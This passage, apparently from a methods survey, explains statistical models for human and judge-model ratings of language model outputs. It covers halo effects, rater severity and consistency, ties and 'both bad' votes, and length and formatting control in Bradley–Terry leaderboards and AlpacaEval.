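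Eckes and Jin applied the model to essays from a German language examination. Among 12 raters using nine criteria, three had a probability of at least .95 of showing halo. Among 18 raters using three criteria, none clearly showed it. Allowing for halo moved examinees by only about one place in the ranking on average, and the model fitted no better than one without halo. Eckes and Jin caution that halo was hard to detect because the raters had scored few essays and many of the criteria were about equally difficult. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) also considers how long raters take.

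This method would miss the kind of halo effect that matters most here. A rater who adds half a logit to every criterion whenever a response has bullet points still scores completeness one logit more harshly than fluency, so their ratings look normal.

High agreement between raters doesn't rule out halo either. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to compare pairs of responses on content and style separately, for 396 items. Agreement was 0.779 on content and 0.641 on style. When the same annotators repeated the task a month later, the figures were 0.736 and 0.615. Jangra and colleagues conclude that style preferences are more subjective. "Style" here means similarity to a particular author's writing, so the result doesn't directly concern a preference for lists or headings.

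The agreement figures are also hard to interpret because the annotators often rated the two responses as similar. As with the many 7s in the summary ratings, much of the agreement could be due to chance. Even real agreement on content could come from a halo effect that the annotators shared. Testing for this would require knowing how often they preferred the same response for both style and content, and whether their judgments of style influenced their judgments of content.

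### One latent quality per criterion

The many-facet Rasch model in its usual form gives each response a single quality, *θ*, and lets the criteria differ only in difficulty. It has no way to describe a response that is clear but wrong. A multidimensional version gives each response a separate quality for every criterion:

log-odds of *k* over *k* − 1 on accuracy = *θ*(accuracy) − *δ*(accuracy) − *ρ* − *τₖ*

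Each of the other qualities, such as clarity and completeness, has a matching line. The analyst usually estimates the correlations between the qualities along with the other parameters.

The model assumes that an accuracy score depends on the accuracy quality and not on the other qualities. It also assumes that, once the qualities and the rater's severity are fixed, one rater's scores for the same response are independent of each other. Halo violates this second assumption, since if Anna likes a response, all her scores for it go up. With several raters per response, an analyst can add a term for each rater's private impression of each response, because Anna's liking for a response doesn't affect Ben's scores.

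An impression that all raters share remains in the estimated qualities, just as it remains in the single *θ* of the usual model. For example, if bullets add 0.7 logits to every rater's accuracy score, the estimated accuracy will be 0.7 logits too high.

Ratings of separate qualities can be informative even when they are highly correlated. Chen and colleagues analysed data from people who had said beforehand how much each attribute mattered to them. Those who gave an attribute relatively high priority also gave relatively high ratings to models that other people considered strong on it. The pattern remained when the researchers removed each model's average across the seven attributes, and it disappeared when they matched priorities with the wrong attributes. The scores therefore contain more than a single general impression, but they may still reflect style. For example, a model's reputation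 for being factual could depend partly on the length of its answers.

### Regressing quality on style features

The other extension keeps a single quality but splits it in two:

quality = content part + style weight × style feature

The style feature might be the number of words, or 1 for a response with bullet points and 0 for one without. The analyst substitutes this expression for *θ* in the many-facet model and estimates the style weight together with the severities. The adjusted score is the content part alone, without the style term.

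If bulleted responses have an average quality 0.8 logits above that of plain ones, the estimated weight for bullets will be about 0.8. But language models may use bullets more when there is more to report. Suppose the content of bulleted responses is 0.3 logits better and the bullets themselves add only 0.5. The adjustment then removes the 0.3 logits due to content as well. If the content is instead 0.3 logits worse and the bullets still add 0.5, the estimated weight will be only 0.2, and the adjusted scores will still attribute 0.3 logits of the bullets' appeal to content.

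We can't tell from the ratings which case applies. If we add any amount to the style weight and subtract that amount times the style feature from each content part, every response's quality stays the same. The regression gives a single answer only because it assumes that the content part is unrelated to the style feature. It also assumes a particular form for the style effect, such as the same gain for every extra hundred words. If no one has measured assertive tone, its effect stays in the content part, just as the effect of unmeasured humour stays in a leaderboard's strengths.

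Chen and colleagues fitted a related regression to raw ratings on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared the ratings one person gave to different responses to the same prompt, which removes any severity that affects those ratings equally, and controlled for the model and the response's position on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, and the same increase in lists and headings with 1.9 more. Later in the conversations, where both responses came from the same model, the weight for length was still positive, at 1.8 points. These results don't show how much of the 5.6 points reflects the appeal of style, because the study did not independently check how accurate or complete the longer responses were.

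The regression could include such a check as another term. With the data from Hosking and colleagues, for example, an analyst could predict the crowdworkers' accuracy judgments from both the researchers' error checks and the tone of the answer. If two answers had the same errors but crowdworkers judged the assertive one more accurate, the weight on tone would capture the difference. That weight would estimate halo fairly directly, provided the tone hadn't also influenced the researchers. An experiment that changes length while holding content fixed serves the same purpose without requiring an expert to check every response.

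## What remains of severity in pairwise choices

With graded scores, an analyst can tell whether a low score reflects a strict rater or a bad response only if raters scored some of the same responses or responses were assigned to raters at random. Pairwise choices avoid much of this problem because one rater judges both responses by the same standard. The rater's other habits can still affect the result, and so can severity if there is a "both bad" button, since stricter raters may press it more often.

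### Why severity cancels

Let *a* and *b* be the qualities of responses A and B, and *ρ* the severity of the rater who compares them. Leaving style and noise aside, the rater's impressions are *a* − *ρ* and *b* − *ρ*. The log-odds of choosing A are the difference between them:

(*a* − *ρ*) − (*b* − *ρ*) = *a* − *b*

Rater severity drops out when a rater compares two responses directly. In the earlier example, response A has a quality of 1.5 and response B has a quality of 1.0, so A leads by half a logit and wins 62% of the time, regardless of the rater.

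| Rater's severity | Finds A acceptable | Finds B acceptable | Prefers A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 92% | 88% | 62% |
| 0 | 82% | 73% | 62% |
| +1 | 62% | 50% | 62% |

Louis Thurstone wrote in 1927 that someone who compares two samples of handwriting in a generous mood will think a little better of both. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, represented this mood as a parameter that shifts a person's impression of every item equally. He showed that the parameter is "eliminated experimentally" in a paired comparison, because the rater judges the difference between the two items and the shift cancels before the analyst sees any data.

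The Rasch model removes the same severity parameter by calculation. Suppose raters accept or reject responses A and B separately, and the analyst keeps only the cases in which a rater accepted exactly one of them. A rater of severity zero accepts only A 22% of the time and only B 13% of the time. A rater of severity +1 accepts only A 31% of the time and only B 19% of the time. For both raters, A is the accepted response in 62% of the remaining cases.

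Raters therefore don't need to overlap, and the analyst needs no assumption about how severity varies among them. Arena can take every vote from a different person. However, an analyst can combine two sets of comparisons only if at least one competitor appears in both (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*).

Andrich supports the argument with an earlier study of events that force people to change their lives. People from four communities had responded to 51 such events one at a time, and two groups of students then compared five of the events in pairs. Once the scales were adjusted to have the same zero and unit, both methods gave the five events the same values.

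Pairwise choices can't show how strict a rater is. Cattelan notes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, the model can't include a rater's age if age only raises or lowers all of that rater's impressions equally.

A rater's influence on a pairwise choice cancels only if it affects both responses equally. A rater who is strict about bulleted answers but not about plain ones marks down only the bulleted response when comparing the two, so differences in taste need to be modeled separately.

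### Position and consistency

Some raters may favour whichever response appears on the left. This adds a constant to the log-odds of choosing the left-hand response, like home advantage in sport. If the constant is 0.2 logits, response A from the table wins 67% of the time on the left and 57% on the right. Randomising the sides brings its average back to 62%. If A always appeared on the left, we couldn't tell from the votes how much of its lead came from its position.

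Human raters seem to have little position preference on average. On Arena, the left and right responses won almost equally often. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was randomised, humans chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while all three judge models in the study favoured it, one of them in more than 60% of cases.

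An even split could hide some raters who favor the left response and others who favor the right. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, tested for position bias more directly by repeating 10% of its comparisons with the two responses swapped. On average, more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same, so at most a small share can have depended on position.

A lopsided split between first and second responses can also arise without rater bias. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons of the responses in *HelpSteer2*. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may have favored the response they read last. The second response also got the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% to 33.9%), but this doesn't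 show which explanation is right, because raters could see both responses when scoring them.

Differences in consistency don't cancel either, because consistency multiplies the gap between the responses. If *γ* (gamma) is a rater's consistency factor, then

log-odds of choosing A = *γ*(*a* − *b*)

A factor of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, in which the better response wins 73% of the time when the gap is 1 logit. With the same gap, it wins 88% of the time with a rater whose factor is 2 and 62% with a rater whose factor is 0.5. Suppose the rater with factor 2 compares models A and B, the rater with factor 0.5 compares C and D, and the true gap is 1 logit in both pairs. An analysis that treats the raters alike will estimate a gap of 2 logits between A and B and 0.5 logits between C and D. Assigning pairs at random prevents this, because every pair then gets a similar mix of raters.

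Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use this formula for human raters. They prove that if raters differ in this way, estimating their factors gives more precise results in large samples than treating all raters alike. Their examples include couriers judging the difficulty of delivery routes, but not people rating the outputs of language models.

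*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to rankings of language models, but its raters are judge models. It uses human preferences only as a benchmark for the results. In its simulations, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 95% confidence intervals narrowed around a biased estimate as votes accumulated, so they missed the true value more and more often. The simulations don't show whether human raters differ enough to cause the same problem.

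The factors need a fixed unit, as the users' weights do in Fradkin and colleagues' model, so Xu and colleagues set the typical factor to 1. The factors can't be estimated if all the competitors are equally good, because there are then no differences in quality for a consistent rater to follow.

An older model, CrowdBT, instead assumes that an unreliable rater sees the difference as well as anyone but sometimes reports the opposite choice. The table compares the two ideas.

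| Rater | Better response wins, gap of 1 logit | Better response wins, gap of 5 logits |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1 | 73% | 99% |
| Factor of 2 | 88% | Over 99% |
| Factor of 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
| Reverses 20% of choices | 64% | 80% |

The two unreliable raters in the last rows look similar when the responses are close. When one response is plainly better, the rater with a low factor usually picks it, but the one who reverses choices is still wrong a fifth of the time. Someone who clicks at random in 40% of comparisons behaves like the rater in the last row, because half of the random clicks land on the worse response.

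*am-ELO* (2025) adds consistency factors to arena ratings and lets them fall below zero. A negative factor means that a rater tends to prefer the weaker model, and the method flags such raters as anomalous. This could catch careless or malicious voters. But the factor measures how closely a rater follows the ranking that the model has learned, not objective correctness, as Xu and colleagues warn about their own version. If most voters believe the made-up employer rankings, a voter who looks them up will disagree with the majority. The model will then give that voter a low factor and discount a vote that was better informed than most.

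Arena voters are also hard to model individually because most cast too few votes to reveal much about their consistency. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million Arena votes from some 492,000 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four each.

### Ties and strength labels

Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. In a common model, a rater calls a tie when their impressions of the two outputs differ by less than some threshold. Suppose A is half a logit better than B. A rater with a threshold of 0.2 logits chooses A 57% of the time, chooses B 33% of the time and calls a tie 9% of the time. With a threshold of 1 logit, the figures are 38%, 18% and 44%.

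The estimated gap then depends on how the analyst treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each side makes A look 0.50 logits better for the first rater and 0.40 for the second. Dropping the ties gives 0.55 and 0.73. Roger Davidson's 1970 model instead assumes that ties take votes from A and B in proportion, so dropping them leaves the gap at 0.5 however often the rater calls a tie.

Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss, which amounts to half a win for each model, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). Dropping ties discards information, because ties are more common between models of similar strength. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.575 between a model pair's tie rate on Arena and the margin between the two models.

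When ties are rare, the method of handling them matters less. Cattelan uses data from 303 students in Vienna who compared six foreign universities. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. A model that split the ties gave London a 66% chance of winning. A model with a threshold gave 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. Splitting that 11% between the two gives London about the same chance as in the first model. Both models ranked the six universities in the same order.

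Some projects forbid ties. Wang and colleagues did so to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. A rater who still sees no difference has to pick one response, and may do so for a trivial reason. In their data, the lean towards the second response was strongest among slight preferences, at 18.5% for the second response and 14.8% for the first. Unsure raters may have chosen the response they had just read, or the second responses may have been slightly better.

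Their raters also had to say whether the winner was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". These labels depend on thresholds too. If A is 1 logit better, a rater whose threshold for "much better" is 0.5 logits will use the label 62% of the time, while a rater whose threshold is 2 logits will use it 27% of the time. The two raters may still always agree about which response is better. Cattelan describes models that give each rater separate thresholds, which is also how the many-facet model handles centrality.

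In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters' agreement on the direction and strength of preferences had a weighted kappa of only 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar verdicts for each pair and removed pairs on which even these were far apart, which raised the kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average verdict near zero raised it to 0.878. The higher figures are a poor guide to how well raters agree, since the procedure selected verdicts for their similarity. They also don't show whether the discarded verdicts came from careless raters or from people who use "much better" more freely. This ambiguity carries over to reward models trained on the labels.

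### "Both bad" votes

A "both bad" button makes severity matter again, because a response now has to meet the rater's standard as well as beat the other response. One way to model this is to treat rejection as a third option with its own utility. The chance of each outcome is then proportional to e raised to its utility. If response A has a utility of 1.0, response B 0.5 and rejection 0, the three weights are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, so the rater rejects both responses 1/5.37, or 19%, of the time.

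| Utility of rejection | A wins | B wins | Both bad | A's share when the rater picks a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 19% | 51% | 62% |

Raising the utility of rejection by 1.5 has the same effect as lowering the utility of both responses by 1.5, as an extra 1.5 logits of severity would. The rater now rejects both responses about half the time but still prefers A in 62% of the remaining cases.

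Severity brings back the ambiguity between strict raters and bad responses. If every model improves by one logit and users raise their standards by one logit, the votes will look the same. Something like this may have happened on Arena. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023, yet the share of "both bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

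To separate the two, Chen and colleagues analyzed about 1.26 million votes on pairs in which both models were fixed versions, such as dated snapshots that the developer had promised not to alter. Of these votes, 17.1% were "both bad", and within the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

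The rise hardly shrank when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, which suggests that harder prompts explain little of it. Even for easy English prompts with a single exchange, it was 1.30 points a month. Individual voters, identified by network address, became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of fussier users was not the only cause. Later arrivals were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The votes don't show whether people had raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws.

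Meanwhile, the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, with a margin of error of about two points over the whole period. It had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. The 2024 results match what the cancellation argument predicts, since severity affected the rejections but not the choices.

The 62% in the table stays stable because of the formula, though, and Chen and colleagues caution that a higher standard could change the stronger model's share. Suppose A wins 75% of the votes on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones, and half the votes that pick a winner are on hard prompts. A's overall share is 62.5%. If users become stricter and reject both answers to half of those hard prompts, A's share falls to 58%, although nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better.

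The way a leaderboard counts rejections can also let severity affect the ranking. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks coding agents by having people play the browser games they build, counts a "both bad" vote as half a win for each side. In the worked example, this shrinks A's lead from 0.5 logits to 0.40 when the rater is lenient and to 0.24 when the rater is strict. If the same mix of raters judges every pair, the main effect is to shrink the gaps between scores. But suppose strict users compare A with C and find A 0.5 logits better, while lenient users compare B with C and find B 0.4 logits better. Counting rejections as half-wins gives A a lead of 0.24 over C and B a lead of 0.32, so B ranks above A. Dropping the rejections would keep the right order here, but would discard the only votes that show whether the responses were any good.

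Raters can use a tie button to reject both responses if there is no button for rejection. In *PARIKSHA*, when both responses contained made-up content, human raters still picked a winner in 53% of cases and judge models did so in 87%. A check of some of the ties suggested that the humans had a higher standard for calling a response good. Some of their ties may therefore have meant that both responses were bad, and this information is lost if a model treats every tie as "equally good".

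### Turning scores into pairs

Many datasets contain graded scores, which an analyst can turn into pairs by treating the response with the higher score as the winner. This is safe when both scores come from the same rater. If Anna is a severe rater and gives one answer a 4 and another a 3, her severity lowered both scores, so it doesn't explain why the first is higher.

It is not safe when the scores come from different raters. If Anna scores response A and Ben scores response B, the difference between their impressions is

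(*a* − *ρ*(Anna)) − (*b* − *ρ*(Ben)) = (*a* − *b*) − (*ρ*(Anna) − *ρ*(Ben))

If Anna scores response A, Ben scores response B, and their severities are +1 and −1, then a quality of 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B gives a difference of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 logits. If they mark responses as acceptable or unacceptable and accept only one of the two, it will be B, the worse response, 82% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such pairs doesn't help, because the model has no term for severity and attributes the whole difference to quality. Averaging scores over several raters before forming the pairs is safe only if the same raters scored both responses.

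In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had eight clinicians rate clinician-written answers to ambiguous psychiatry questions from 0 to 100. The researchers compared only scores that the same clinician had given to answers to the same question, so the clinician's severity cancelled out. Their model also includes a consistency factor and an offset for each clinician. The offset can't measure severity, because none remains in the comparisons. It raises the chance that the model assigns to whichever answer the analyst lists first, so it acts more like a position preference.

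Even when both scores in a pair come from the same rater, severity can affect which pairs exist. A lenient rater who gives most responses the top score produces many ties, and Lamparth and colleagues form no pairs from ties. That rater therefore influences the result less than one who spreads scores over the whole scale. Ties also hide real preferences. When two responses in *HelpSteer2* had the same helpfulness score, Wang and colleagues' raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

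In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people use both formats, though to judge Chinese paintings rather than text. Fifteen experts worked in three panels, each with its own 50 paintings. Each expert scored the panel's paintings from 1 to 5 on five criteria, then, after a two-day break, compared 612 pairs of them on the same criteria.

The experts' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may reflect differences between the paintings each panel rated. Harsh or generous marking can't affect which painting an expert prefers, but other habits appeared in their pairwise choices. Some experts never called a tie, while one did in 25.7% of comparisons. The share of wins for the painting labelled A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across experts, which could mean that they favoured that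 position or that better paintings appeared there more often.

The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. The cancellation of severity does not explain this difference, because the measure uses a separate ranking for each expert, and marking every painting one point lower leaves an expert's ranking unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also turned each expert's scores into pairwise preferences, which removes severity as well. The experts still agreed more when they chose directly, with a kappa of 0.373 against 0.306 for the preferences derived from scores.

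Something other than severity must therefore explain the difference. With only five possible scores for 50 paintings, many paintings must share a score. The experts also spent about 108 hours on the comparisons and 7 on the scores, and they already knew the paintings when they began comparing them. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of judgments from each format, and conclude that it comes from the format itself, but this check does not control for the experts' familiarity with the paintings.

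Zhao and colleagues then combined the two formats. They ordered the paintings by the comparisons and placed that order on the scale from 1 to 5 using a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. This supplies the absolute level that choices lack, but the level still depends on the panel's severity, because five stricter experts could have made the same choices and scored every painting lower.

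## Adding length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model

Comparing two responses cancels the rater's severity but not the appeal of length and formatting, which the plain Bradley–Terry model counts as part of a language model's strength. The style-adjusted version, which leaderboards call style control, adds the style differences between the two responses to the formula. With length as the only style feature, it is

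log-odds that A beats B = *a* − *b* + *w* × *z*

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two language models, and *z* measures how much longer A's response is than B's. The style weight *w* is the amount that one unit of *z* adds to the log-odds that A's response is preferred. Each further feature, such as the number of headers, adds its own weight times the difference in that feature between the two responses.

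### Fitting the regression

Li and colleagues fit this formula by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Each vote is one row of a table. Each language model has a column, called a model indicator, which is 1 if that model was shown on the left, −1 if it was shown on the right and 0 if it wasn't shown. Further columns hold the style differences, left minus right. Three votes might look like this, with lengths in tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process):

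| Vote | A | B | C | Length difference | Left won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (500 tokens) against B (300) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C (400) against A (600) | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.20 | 0 |
| B (450) against C (150) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 1 |

To predict the log-odds that the left-hand response wins, the regression multiplies each model's column by that model's strength and each style column by its weight, then adds the products. It fits the strengths and weights together, in the same way as the plain Bradley–Terry model fits the strengths alone. The leaderboard ranks the models by their fitted strengths.

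Suppose the fitted weight for length is 1.2. When model A writes 500 tokens and model B writes 300, the length difference is (500 − 300)/(500 + 300) = 0.25, so length adds 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3 to A's log-odds of winning. If A wins 60% of such votes, its raw advantage is 0.4 logits. Subtracting the 0.3 leaves 0.1, so the fitted model predicts that A would win only 52% of the time if the two responses were equally long. In leaderboard points, A's lead shrinks from 69 to 17.

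### Units of length and the size of a weight

The length difference in this example is A's length minus B's, divided by their sum:

(500 − 300) / (500 + 300) = 0.25

Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length because 20 extra tokens are hardly noticeable in a response of 500 but double a response of 20. The formula gives 0.02 for 520 tokens against 500, and 0.33 for 40 against 20. The score depends only on the ratio of the lengths, so a response twice as long as the other always scores 0.33 and one three times as long scores 0.5. No response can score more than 1.

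The formula suits length better than counts of formatting. If only the first response has headers, the formula gives 1 whether it has one header or twenty. If neither response has a header, the formula divides zero by zero, and the analyst has to set the difference to zero by convention.

The size of a weight depends on the unit of the difference. The 1.2 in the example is the gain in logits for a difference of 1, which occurs only if the other response is empty. A more natural unit is the standard deviation, the typical size of the difference across all the votes. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the difference of 0.25 becomes 1.25 standard deviations, and the weight becomes 0.24 per standard deviation. The product is still 0.3 logits, and the ranking doesn't change. But if one study reported 1.2 and another reported 0.24, a reader who didn't check the units would conclude that the first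 had found five times the effect of the second.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the original version of Li and colleagues' post, divides by the sum and then applies a step called "normalize", which presumably converts the result to standard deviations. The weight for length is 0.249. If so, a length difference of one standard deviation gives the longer response a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, an advantage of about 43 leaderboard points. The weights for lists, headers and bold text are 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019 in the same unit, so length matters about eight times as much as lists, the most heavily weighted kind of formatting.

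A weight per standard deviation also depends on which responses are in the data. If developers made their models' responses more similar in length and the standard deviation fell by half, the weight would also fall by half, even though users liked length as much as before.

### What determines a style weight

A model's strength is one number for all its responses, so it can't explain why the model does better in some votes than in others. Suppose A writes 500 tokens for some prompts and 300 for others, while B always writes 300. A leads by 0.4 logits when its response is longer and by 0.1 when the lengths are equal. The strengths are the same in both cases, so the fit attributes the extra 0.3 logits to the normalized length difference, (500 − 300)/(500 + 300) = 0.25, which gives a weight of 1.2. Every model whose responses vary in length contributes such evidence, and with millions of votes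 the estimate can be precise. It doesn't show whether the longer responses won because they were longer or because they contained more.

If A always writes 500 tokens and B always writes 300, the votes between them can't determine the length weight. A strength gap of 0.1 with a weight of 1.2, a gap of 0.4 with a weight of 0, and a gap of −0.2 with a weight of 2.4 all predict that A wins 60% of the time. The negative gap would make B the better model.

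Votes on other models can determine the length weight. If model C's responses vary in length, the votes on them may give a weight of 1.2, which the fit then also uses for A and B. A's adjusted score then depends on the assumption that extra length helps A exactly as much as it helps C.

Adding models that never vary in length provides very little information about the length weight. Suppose three models always write 200, 400 and 800 tokens. The normalized length difference is 0.33 between neighbours and 0.60 between the shortest and the longest. If the last figure were 0.67, the sum of the two steps, changing the three models' strengths could reproduce any effect of length exactly. The only evidence about the weight therefore comes from the shortfall of 0.07. At a weight of 1.2, this shortfall amounts to 0.08 logits, or about two percentage points in an even contest. Any small cycle in preferences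 among the three models could produce or hide a discrepancy of that size. If the analyst uses the plain difference in tokens instead, there is no shortfall, and the votes contain no information about the weight.

The method can't separate a feature's effect from a model's strength when that model always uses the feature and no other model does. Suppose model D puts an emoji in every response and no other model ever uses one. The emoji column is then 1 when D is on the left, −1 when D is on the right and 0 otherwise, exactly like D's own column. Raising the emoji weight by half a logit and lowering D's strength by half a logit leaves every prediction unchanged. Adding more opponents that never use emoji would not help. Statisticians call this problem collinearity, meaning that one column can be calculated from the others.

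Software may still give an answer. In a post on extending the Bradley–Terry model, Arena adds a penalty for large coefficients, called regularization, partly to make the solution unique. Suppose D leads all the other models, which are fixed at zero, by 0.8 logits. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would set D's strength and the emoji weight at 0.4 each, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. D's place in the ranking would then depend on the penalty, since any other split of the 0.8 would fit the votes equally well.

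Real models are rarely this uniform in length. But if a model nearly always writes long responses, the effect of length is hard to separate from its strength, so the margin of error on its adjusted strength should be wider.

### Features that occur together

Long responses tend to have more lists, headers and bold text than short ones, so the estimated effect of each feature depends on which others are in the model. LMSYS fitted the model to the votes with all four features, with length alone and with formatting alone.

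| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Without length in the model, the weight for lists is more than three times as large. Every row uses the same votes, so the larger weight can't mean that users liked lists more. It is larger because it includes some of the effect of length. A style weight is the effect of a feature when the other features in the model are equal, so it can change whenever the analyst adds or drops another feature.

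*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes in an arena for data analysis, where 779 users chose between pairs of reports that AI agents had written about the users' own data. The researchers fitted nine features one at a time and then all together, and every fit included terms for the competing models and for position. The results are reported as odds ratios. Each is the factor by which the odds of winning change when a feature increases by one standard deviation. An odds ratio of 1.28 is the same as a weight of 0.25 logits.

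| Feature | Odds ratio, fitted alone | Odds ratio, fitted with the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| Pages | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Figures | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| Tables | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| Running time | 1.83 | 1.59 |

When word count is fitted alone, reports with more words are more likely to win. In the joint fit, the estimate of 0.81 suggests that more words hurt, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 1.26, so the data are compatible with a clear penalty, no effect or a modest benefit. Reports with more words usually have more pages too, so few votes help separate the two effects. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to justify advising developers to cut words. The results for figures, tables and running time are much more robust.

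Uncertainty about the separate weights for length and formatting affects the ranking less if these features always rise and fall together, because the total correction stays about the same however the fit divides it. The uncertainty matters more for a model with an unusual combination, such as long responses in plain prose, because its score depends on how much of the effect the fit assigns to length rather than to lists.

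### One weight for every prompt

The formula uses the same length weight whether a prompt asks for an essay or a capital city. Suppose the true weight is 2.4 on open-ended prompts and 0 on factual ones, and half the votes come from each type. A common weight would come out near 1.2. If a model's responses are longer than its rivals' on every prompt, the adjustment takes away too little on open-ended prompts and too much on factual ones, and the errors roughly cancel. But a model that is wordy only on factual questions would lose points even though its length hadn't helped it win votes.

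Users seem to respond to style differently in different settings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company found in August 2025 that style had different effects in its search arena, where models look up information on the web, than in ordinary chat. It made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default for search while it studied the question. LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, reported that the style weights for text had been fairly stable over time. This supports using old and new votes together, but the average effect of style can be stable even when the effect varies greatly between prompts.

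One remedy is to fit separate weights for each category of prompt. LMSYS published a separate style-controlled ranking for hard prompts, but even a narrow category includes both questions that need a long answer and questions that don't. The formula also assumes a straight-line effect, as the regression on graded scores does, so it can't represent users who like a response twice as long as its rival but dislike one five times as long.

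### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, adjusted its leaderboard in this way before Arena did. It has a judge model compare a language model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, favored long responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were the same length. Li and colleagues cite this work as a precedent, but its results concern a judge model, not human raters.

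Their formula has three parts. The first is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. The second is a length weight multiplied by

tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A response one standard deviation longer scores 0.76 and one two standard deviations longer scores 0.96, so further padding gains almost nothing. The third part allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length part to zero and average the predicted chances of winning over all the instructions.

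They also give each model its own length weight, whereas Arena uses one for all models. This has the practical advantage that existing models' scores don't change when a new one joins. It also means a model's weight has to be estimated from its own responses.

The adjustment made the benchmark harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the adjustment, these win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models in common the improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still reflected any preference its voters had for longer responses. The better match therefore suggests that length influenced the judge model more than it influenced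 people, not that people were indifferent to it.

Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own method by cutting GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short responses lost, as they should have, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. But nearly all the losing responses were now short, and the remaining responses were good. This deliberate collinearity led the regression to attribute the losses to length and predict a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A mild penalty on the length weight, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model's strength first, lowered the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

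The same trick should gain less under Arena's common weight, because votes on other models largely determine that weight. In the worked example, even an empty response would recover at most 1.2 logits.

### Style and sentiment control in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, introduced style control in August 2024. The table shows some of the changes in the overall ranking.

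| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th | 5th | 4th | 4th |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th | 6th | 4th | 6th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th | 8th | 11th | 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th | 15th | 15th | 18th |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th | 14th | 8th | 10th |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had ranked level with much larger ones, and both fell after the adjustment. This was consistent with the complaint that prompted the post, that GPT-4o mini ranked suspiciously high and Claude suspiciously low. But the complaint was based on anecdotes, so the agreement is weak evidence that the new ranking is more accurate. The changes in rank also depended on which features were included. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from adjusting for length and eight from adjusting for formatting.

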